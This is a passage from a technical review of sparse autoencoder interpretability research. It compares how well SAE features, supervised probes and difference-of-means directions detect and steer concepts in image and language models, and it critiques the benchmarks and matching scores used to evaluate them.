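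$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose 100 edits replace a solid belly with a striped one. If the "striped" group switches on in 40 pairs and off in 10, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.30. If the "solid" group switches off in 35 pairs and on in 10, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.25, and the score is 0.55. The maximum score is 2 for the birds but 1 for synCOCO, where the edits add nothing.

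The always-active feature scores 0 on this test, even if it matches a common attribute well. But a feature that is weakly active before the edit and strongly active after it also scores 0.

The researchers checked for side effects by recording how often an edit switched the group of an untouched attribute on or off. This happened in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider these rates low, and random switches in both directions would mostly cancel in the perturbation score. Still, the 21% rate means that the groups for bird attributes are not very selective. Some of these switches could come from faulty edits, or from groups that share a feature, such as one for yellow in both "yellow crown" and "yellow throat".

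### Results for CLIP and DINOv2

Klotz and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on activations from CLIP and DINOv2, with six dictionary sizes from 128 to 4,096 features. All except the JumpReLU SAEs had 32 active features per photograph. For comparison, they trained a supervised linear probe for each attribute and evaluated its yes-or-no predictions in the same way.

On CUB, every SAE design matched the attributes much less well than the probes did. The activations therefore contain attribute information that neither single SAE features nor groups of three isolate. Groups consistently did better than single features, but the effect of dictionary size depended on the design. The table shows the results for CLIP and the bird attributes.

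| | Matching score | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | rises up to 2,048 features, then drops | peaks early, then falls sharply |
| BatchTopK | peaks at 512 features | closely follows the matching score |
| Matryoshka | peaks at 256 features | closely follows the matching score |
| JumpReLU | dips at 256 features, then rises up to 4,096 | roughly stable for groups |

Larger TopK dictionaries show most clearly why matching is not enough, because they contained features that agreed better with the labels but responded worse when the attribute changed. This may be because large dictionaries have features for particular species or types of scene. A feature for one species could match that species' attributes but not respond to a new belly pattern on a different bird.

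The fixed number of active features may also contribute to the decline. With 32 features active per photograph, the average feature is active on 25% of photographs in the smallest dictionary but on only 0.8% in the largest, and a rarely active feature is unlikely to switch on after an edit. Varying the number of active features along with the dictionary size would separate the two explanations.

On COCO with CLIP, matching improved as dictionaries grew to about 512 to 1,024 features, then levelled off. Larger dictionaries responded less to edits in every SAE design except Matryoshka, which scored lower overall. With DINOv2, the declines were smaller, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes. The researchers recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but the best size depends on the network, the data and the SAE design.

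Across all designs and sizes, SAEs with higher matching scores tended to respond better to the edits on synCUB. On synCOCO, the correlation was near zero for groups of features and negative for single features, so a matching score cannot replace the perturbation test.

Labels limit both tests. For "orange upperparts", the most strongly activating photographs showed four orange birds, but three were orange underneath instead. For "striped breast", the retrieved birds had stripes, but some labels were wrong. No feature group represented "purple underparts", perhaps because very few photographs show them.

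### Measures that do not separate trained from random SAEs

Klotz and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. Their matching score dropped clearly in both controls, and the perturbation score fell almost to zero. Three established measures did worse:

- The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are, barely distinguished the three conditions.
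- The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which trains a predictor to relate features to attributes, had the same problem on CUB but not on COCO.
- CKNNA, which measures whether images that are close together in activation space stay close in the code, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

CKNNA, like coverage, was higher for random dictionaries. An untrained encoder can preserve distances between images without having any feature for a concept.

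An untrained SAE is an easy control to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used harder controls, in which part of the SAE was random and the rest was trained. One of its tests on the language model Gemma 2 2B transfers feature activations from one word to another. After a transfer from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. Fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72–0.74 at the less sparse settings. SAEs with fixed random atoms scored 0.57–0.62, and SAEs whose atoms had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions reached 0.78.

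The last of these results is less damaging than it looks, because an atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a concept direction orthogonal to that start. That is far more than expected by chance in over 2,000 dimensions. The fixed random atoms are a cleaner control. They did worse than trained atoms, but well enough to show that a good score on an intervention test does not prove that an SAE has learned concepts. Klotz and colleagues did not test partly random SAEs, so it is unclear how well their perturbation score would distinguish these from trained SAEs.

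Some intervention tests give worse SAEs higher scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined two tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for language-model SAEs. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the features that matter most to a probe for one class and checks that probes for related classes still work. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a biased probe, for instance on data in which all doctors are men, and checks whether removing gender features reduces the bias. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained.

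Chanin also built an ideal SAE for synthetic data, with exactly the right atoms and activities for the 4,096 most common concepts. On Spurious Correlation Removal, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the ideal one at the standard setting, which removes ten features. These two kinds of test gave conflicting results for AbsTopK, the SAE with signed codes, so they are weak evidence for either side of that dispute.

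### Concepts as sets of inputs

Zhang and colleagues provide a theory for this kind of matching. They treat a concept as the set of its examples and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. A concept is learned when the inputs that activate every feature in some group match the concept's examples. The theory defines three levels of success.

| | What the group of features must do | When a suitable group of ReLU features can exist |
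|---|---|---|
| Detection | be active on every example of the concept | always, since a feature can be active on everything |
| Separation | also exclude every other input in the data | if no other input lies in the convex hull of the concept's activations |
| Approximation | match the concept's region throughout activation space, including where there are no data | if the concept fills a convex region |

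In the earlier example, plain bellies were at 0, faintly striped ones at 1, and boldly striped ones at 2. A single ReLU feature cannot isolate the faintly striped bellies because it has only one flat boundary. Two features can isolate them if one is active above 0.5 and the other below 1.5, since only faintly striped bellies activate both.

How closely a group of features approximates a concept's region matters for inputs unlike those in the dataset. A group can separate striped bellies from all other photographs in the dataset and still be active in large parts of the space that contain none of those photographs, where an unfamiliar image might fall. Each extra feature adds a flat boundary and can make the fit tighter. For a concept that fills a smooth convex region in $r$ dimensions, the theory guarantees that the error falls at least as fast as $m^{-2/(r-1)}$ with $m$ features. At that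 rate, halving the error takes twice as many features in three dimensions but 1,024 times as many in 21.

These results show that suitable features could exist, but not that training finds them. The theory also provides a way to test a trained SAE. A researcher takes all the features that are active on every example of the concept and finds the inputs on which all of them are active. This is the smallest set containing the whole concept that any group of the SAE's features can pick out. If it includes other kinds of input, the SAE's features cannot separate the concept from them.

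Zhang and colleagues tested groups of features on 15 concepts, made up of ten ImageNet classes and five star ratings for sentences from restaurant and shop reviews. They ranked the features by F1 and combined the best ones. In one ReLU SAE, the F1 score for "tench", a kind of fish, rose from 0.446 with one feature to 0.768 with five. For one-star reviews, it rose from 0.541 to 0.590 with three. For 13 of the 15 concepts, the best ReLU result used more than one feature.

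However, when TopK SAEs were included, a single TopK feature gave the best result for 12 of the 15. A TopK feature can represent a complicated region, but only in combination with the rest of the dictionary, because the features that compete with it add their own boundaries.

SAEs could also partly detect a class that was missing from their training data. With tench in the training data, one TopK feature detected it with an F1 score of 0.98. Without tench, the best group of features still reached 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74, and the group missed 39% of the tench photographs. Finding a group that matches a label therefore does not show that the SAE learned the concept, because features learned for other things may happen to combine well.

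As in the bird experiments, supervision had a clear advantage. A linear classifier had an F1 score of 0.998 on the ImageNet classes, compared with 0.897 for the best TopK combinations and 0.752 for ReLU. The classifier was scored on the same photographs it was trained on, so the comparison is not quite fair.

A further test used 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and nearly 169,000 words and word fragments, with their first letters as the concepts. For each letter, the researchers took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the words starting with it. This feature corresponded closely to the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for B, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests a concept more like "B near the start". A verbal rule for this feature had an F1 score of 0.93 on a sample with fixed numbers of positive and negative examples, but only 0.55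 on the whole vocabulary. Tests on balanced samples can therefore make a match look much better than it is.

### Combining features with "or" and with "and"

Klotz and colleagues count a group of features as active if any member is active, whereas Zhang and colleagues require all members to be active. (Klotz and colleagues' printed formula for the matching score uses "and", but their algorithm uses "or".) The appropriate rule depends on how the SAE has divided the concept. If one feature responds to striped bellies on dark birds and another to striped bellies on pale birds, the "or" rule captures the whole concept, while the "and" rule captures none of it.

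Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with an example split into stripes and belly region. Combining the two with "or" would include birds with striped wings and birds with plain bellies. Combining them with "and" works better, though not perfectly. Part of the gap between SAE features and supervised probes could therefore come from the matching rule. A method that allowed both rules might find better matches, but it would also find more accidental ones, so it would need a stronger control.

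### Close matches that are never active

A simpler test is to present a concept and check whether its matched feature is active at all. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports this test in a small audit by one independent researcher, mostly on toy models. The main model compressed 32 properties into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on the model's activations and counted a property as recovered if some atom had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with the property's direction. Bal then presented each property alone in 500 inputs.

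Inputs contained fewer than two properties on average. The well-trained SAE had four active features per input, while a deliberately degraded one had 13. In the first run, the matched feature was never active for 2 of the 22 properties (9%) in the well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 (77%) in the degraded one. The 77% is a share of all 22 properties, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold. Only about 11% of the degraded SAE's matches passed that threshold, and the paper names only one of the 17 inactive matches as passing, with a cosine of 0.92.

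A second run, with stricter control of numerical randomness, gives a fairer picture:

| | Properties with a cosine of at least 0.90 | Matched feature never active |
|---|---|---|
| Well-trained SAE | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Degraded SAE | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) |

These five matches had absolute cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998, so a stricter threshold would not have helped much. Each involved a pair of properties that the toy model stored in opposite directions. The SAE learned one feature for each pair, and ignoring the cosine's sign made that feature look like a match for both properties. Since activations cannot be negative, the feature was active for only one of them. With the sign included, the other property's cosine would have been close to −1, so that property would not have counted as recovered.

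The audit is therefore mainly a reason to avoid absolute cosines, which the geometric alignment score also uses. It is weaker evidence that features with a high positive cosine are often inactive, though feature absorption is known to be one possible cause. Chanin's synthetic data give broader evidence that a feature can match a direction without being active when it should be. As SAEs used more active features, their atoms continued to match the true directions well, but in most designs the features were active at the right times less reliably.

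The five atoms could still be used for steering even though they were inactive. Subtracting the atom from the activation strongly increased the property stored in the opposite direction, and the effect on that property was 143 to 310 times the average effect on the others. Monitoring and steering therefore need separate tests, since monitoring these features would miss the property entirely even though steering with the correct sign works.

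Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2, using difference-of-means directions for 83 concepts, each estimated from eight positive and eight negative prompts. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched features (14%) was never active. With so few cases, the true share of inactive features among matches could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to 58%. One feature was closest to the directions for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The cosines alone cannot show whether it represents something the prompts have in common or the estimated directions share an error.

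## Supervised directions and autoencoder features in language models

On the bird photographs, supervised probes detected attributes better than SAE features did. With a language model, researchers can also test whether adding a vector to the activations changes the model's text as intended. Two large studies from early 2025 compared supervised directions with SAE features in these ways, and SAE features did worse in both. According to Peng and colleagues, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind responded by announcing that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

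### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection and steering at two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the verbal descriptions of features in the public Gemma Scope SAEs. The training data for each concept were 72 texts about it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model. The detection test also included harder negative examples, in which a related word had a different meaning.

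The standard SAE entry used the feature whose description had supplied the concept. It used that feature's encoder vector for detection and its atom for steering. A second entry used the training labels to choose the feature that best separated the two sets of texts. To evaluate steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose a steering strength for each concept, then scored the responses to the other half.

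| | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

AUROC is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Using labels instead of descriptions to choose the feature closed about 90% of the gap to the difference of means. This suggests that the dictionaries usually contained a feature that could separate the texts, but it was often not the one with the matching description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor SAE results partly reflect the quality of these automatic descriptions.

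The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. One reason may be that GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples but not the ordinary negative ones, so a supervised method could partly learn to recognise its style. The harder negatives limit this advantage because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too.

The distinction between reading and writing directions explains some of the steering results. A probe's weights are a reading direction, and they were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE atoms. The difference of means is a writing direction and steered more than twice as well as the probe. It also detected concepts as well as the probe, which is unexpected for a writing direction. With only 144 examples per concept, a probe may be unable to estimate which distractors to subtract.

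The difference of means and the atoms are both writing directions, so the distinction does not explain why the difference of means steered better. Its advantage was modest, with wins on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half. Using labels to choose features made no difference to steering, probably because the features were chosen only for how well they detect the concept.

ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, shows that one direction can both detect a concept and steer the model's output. During training, the direction is added to the model's activations, with a strength that depends on how strongly that direction detects the concept in the text, and is adjusted to make the example texts more probable. The direction is therefore trained directly on its effect on the output, whereas the difference of means only describes how activations differ between texts with and without the concept.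 Even so, prompting the model to mention the concept steered it considerably better.

### Sparse probing

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for situations where SAE features should help a classifier. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They trained ordinary probes on Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last word or word fragment of each text. They trained SAE probes on only the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

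In their main test, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They started with five basic methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, then added SAE probes and checked whether the chosen method did better on new data. With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly.

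The researchers expected SAE probes to do better under harder conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the data, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. The researchers repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

Peng and colleagues explain such results by noting that an SAE's code contains less information than the activation it came from. This explanation works well when labels are plentiful. But when labels are scarce, the main difficulty is choosing among the many directions that fit the examples, and a dictionary of meaningful features ought to make that choice easier. The results with few examples are therefore stronger evidence against current SAEs than the results with many. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a dictionary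 of the network's true concepts might help only a little.

SAE probes also performed worse when the type of text changed. On one dataset, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 and the feature was not active on the French phrase, so its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad. Removing features that seemed irrelevant helped only slightly, and on only two of three datasets, so most of the problem came from relevant features that did not generalise.

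An earlier report of good results with SAE probes may have depended on a weak baseline. When SAE probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, the share of datasets on which they beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last position. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes learn how to combine all positions, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

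Newer SAE designs may narrow the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports a clearer gain for SAEs that score features by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation. The best single features from these SAEs predicted labels better than those from a standard BatchTopK SAE, although both designs reconstructed the activations about equally well. The gain was largest for detecting languages and computer code, and was still 9.1% without those tasks. These gains are relative to other SAEs and do not show an improvement over supervised probes.

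### Steering with better-chosen features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenge the AxBench result on steering more directly in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that SAE features can steer well if researchers label them with real data instead of automatic descriptions. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well frequent activity of the feature in a post predicted the tag.

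Their measure is an F1 score calculated as if only one post in 1,000 had the tag. If a feature responds to a share $t$ of the posts with the tag and a share $f$ of the others, the score is

$$\frac{2t}{2t + 999f + (1 - t)}.$$

A feature that responds to 60% of the tagged posts and 1% of the others scores 0.10, while one that responds to 20% and 0.01% scores 0.31. If the classes were equally common, the first feature would score 0.75 and the second 0.33. Jørgensen and Hansen prefer the more selective feature because users often leave out tags for topics that their posts mention only briefly.

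They kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs in each forum, after excluding tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output. In AxBench, LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights, had scored about 0.6 on Gemma 2 9B. Steering the same model with the selected features worked about as well on several forums. Prompting was still better. Randomly chosen features with their public descriptions steered poorly, which confirms the original AxBench result for such features.

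The study shows that some atoms are good steering vectors. It does not show that an SAE has a good steering vector for any given concept, because the researchers did not fix the concepts in advance. They could keep the 50 best matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 features, whereas AxBench required a feature for each of its 500 concepts. The comparison with LoRA also uses different concepts, and simple tags like "baseball" are easier to steer towards, as shown by the rise in prompting scores. A fair test would also steer with a difference of means calculated for each of the 50 tags.

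The study also narrows down what caused the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen used sparser SAEs than AxBench did, but the added sparsity made little difference. Excluding features with little effect on the output helped only modestly. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their original descriptions, so the improvement did not come only from better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say that they chose the strength separately for each concept.

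### Cosines between the two kinds of vector

Few studies measure how close supervised directions and SAE atoms are in a language model. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) gives the most detailed figures. Xie compared two steering vectors for instructions such as answering in capital letters. The first was the average difference between activations on prompts with and without the instruction. The second was the atom of a single SAE feature, which Xie found by encoding both versions of each prompt and looking for features that were among the most active only when the instruction was present. Encoding the prompts separately avoids the errors that arise when an SAE encodes a difference vector directly.

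For 11 of the 12 instructions tested on Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between the two vectors was between 0.30 (answering in Hindi) and 0.52 (answering in Italian). For the other instruction, which was about answer length, it was 0.10. For vectors that make the model reason step by step, the cosine was 0.22 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.35 in the larger one.

Xie does not report the cosine expected by chance. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so even the best match among 16,384 random atoms would have an absolute cosine of about 0.07. Trained atoms can match unrelated vectors just as poorly. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compared the atoms of an SAE trained to study fine-tuning with Gemma Scope atoms in the same number of dimensions, and found a mean best cosine of 0.071. The paper interprets this as weak alignment because it compares the figure with zero, the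 average for a single random pair. But the best match among random atoms would be about as high, so the two dictionaries are no more alike than expected by chance.

Most of Xie's cosines are far above this level, but some of the similarity may be unrelated to the particular instruction. The difference vectors for capital and lowercase letters have a cosine above 0.5, although the instructions are opposites. Both vectors come from comparing prompts that contain an extra instruction with prompts that don't, so they probably share a component for "there is a rule to follow". The atom chosen for capital letters belongs to a feature described as "rules and conditions in user agreements", and it may match this shared component. Calculating the atom's cosine with the vectors for other instructions would test this.

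The cosines also do not predict which vector steers better. The table shows how often the model obeyed an instruction that was missing from its prompt, and the last column gives the rate for the most successful atom Xie tried.

| | Cosine | Difference of means | SAE atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 0.49 | 65.5% | 81.6% |
| Lowercase letters | 0.50 | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| JSON (a data format) | 0.45 | 97.6% | 43.9% |

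The three cosines are almost the same, but the atom did clearly better than the difference vector on capital letters and clearly worse on JSON. A cosine of 0.45 means the atom accounts for only about 20% of the difference vector's squared length. The cosine does not show whether the remaining 80% helps, though for JSON it evidently did. Xie found three features related to JSON, so summing their atoms might have worked better than using any one, but the study tested only single atoms. Each result also comes from a single run.

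The reasoning experiments suggest that such vectors may differ in effect largely because they produce different opening words. On a set of school mathematics problems, the difference of means raised the larger model's accuracy from 22% to 59%, and the SAE atom raised it to 52%. The difference of means made the model begin its answers with "First", and just adding that word to the prompt gave 58%. Adding "to" gave 52%, the same as the atom. On another set of problems, the atom did better, with 71% against 56% for the difference of means.

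### Discovering concepts and using known ones

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, and they use the distinction between known and unknown concepts to explain the conflicting results. They argue that the negative results all come from tasks, such as detection and steering, that start with a known concept. In the tasks with the best positive results, the researcher is trying to find the concept, for example by asking what makes people click on a headline.

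Their main example is a method for finding patterns in large collections of text. It trains an SAE on vectors that represent the texts, selects the features that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models, from prompting a language model, or from the same procedure without an SAE. Human raters also found them more helpful. In another example, researchers used a method closely related to SAEs to show that a language model represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line of a couplet. They confirmed this by intervening on the model.

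Unreliable features are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, a researcher can label which headlines are about protests and test the idea without the SAE. A feature that misses half of the protest headlines would be a poor detector, but it can still lead to the right hypothesis.

This check works for claims about texts, but not for claims about what a network represents. Labelling more sentences about living rooms would not have revealed that the "living room" feature ignores French, unless someone thought to include French sentences. Testing claims about the network requires interventions or new kinds of input, as in the rhyming example. An SAE's list of candidates is also incomplete, since SAEs trained from different random seeds find partly different features.

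AxBench provides some indirect support for the argument. Labelled data cost less than a cent per concept, so Wu and colleagues could build supervised dictionaries of 16,000 directions. Supervised directions did better than SAE features once the concepts were known, but the list of concepts came from descriptions of SAE features.

Kantamneni and colleagues provide evidence against a sharp division. An SAE feature led them to notice that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled. Another revealed that, in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. These are the kind of discoveries Peng and colleagues have in mind. But Kantamneni's team later found that an ordinary probe could reveal the same problems if they examined the texts on which it disagreed with the labels or was most active. Claims about discovery therefore also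 need to be tested against supervised baselines, at least when there is a labelled outcome to train a probe on. The SAE's remaining advantage is that it can split one prediction into several properties that a probe combines in a single direction.

Peng and colleagues do not claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen's results fit this more cautious position. The distinction between known and unknown concepts better describes where SAEs have a comparative advantage than where they can work at all.

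### Putting labelled concepts into the dictionary

If researchers know some concepts in advance but also want to find others, they can combine the two approaches. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, reserve one feature for each labelled concept and leave the rest of the dictionary free. They first train the SAE in the usual way and then continue training with labels. Leaving out the weights of the terms, the loss in the second stage is

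$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} + L_{\text{align}} + L_{\perp} + L_{\text{val}}.$$

- $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual loss for reconstruction and sparsity.
- $L_{\text{align}}$ rewards the SAE for making the reserved feature of the correct concept more active than the other reserved features.
- $L_{\perp}$ penalises correlations between reserved and free features, so that the free features do not also encode the labelled concepts.
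- $L_{\text{val}}$ requires the reserved features to contain enough information to predict the answer to the question.

For each reserved feature, the labels affect only the encoder vector (the reading direction), which resembles a row of a CBM. The reconstruction loss trains the feature's atom (the writing direction), as it does any other atom. Training the two directions differently avoids the main fault of treating CBM rows as atoms.

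The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with questions about 1,000 invented people. The six concepts were relations such as birth date and university, and the SAE had 10,000 free features. Switching activity from one reserved feature to another made the model answer about the other relation in 94.8% of cases. A harder test used 20 relations and questions that combined two of them ("Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?"). In that test, swaps succeeded four times as often as with a standard SAE.

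These questions suit the method unusually well because each simple question is about exactly one relation, and $L_{\text{align}}$ makes the reserved features compete, with only one correct for each question. A bird can have a striped belly and a red wing at once, so bird attributes would need a separate yes-or-no loss for each feature. $L_{\text{val}}$ also encourages a feature's activity to encode the answer itself, such as a particular university, as well as the relation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match results from training and does not necessarily reflect how the model organises its concepts. A high cosine between a reserved atom and a supervised direction would therefore be weak evidence of what an unsupervised SAE can find.

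The other two methods have been tested on models that work with images. The concept bottleneck SAE, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, is based on the finding that SAE dictionaries often lack the concepts users want. It removes features that are hard to interpret or steer with and adds new ones for chosen concepts. Across vision-language models and image generators, this improved interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. The finding about missing concepts supports the cautious reading of the Stack Exchange results, where the researchers could choose concepts the dictionary represented well.

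Luo and colleagues rely less on labels in their work on making vision-language models safer. They use difference-of-means vectors only to initialize the SAE's atoms, which ordinary training can then move. If an atom stays close to its concept vector, the reason could be the concept itself or that training rarely moves any atom far. Training a second SAE from random vectors of the same lengths would distinguish these explanations.
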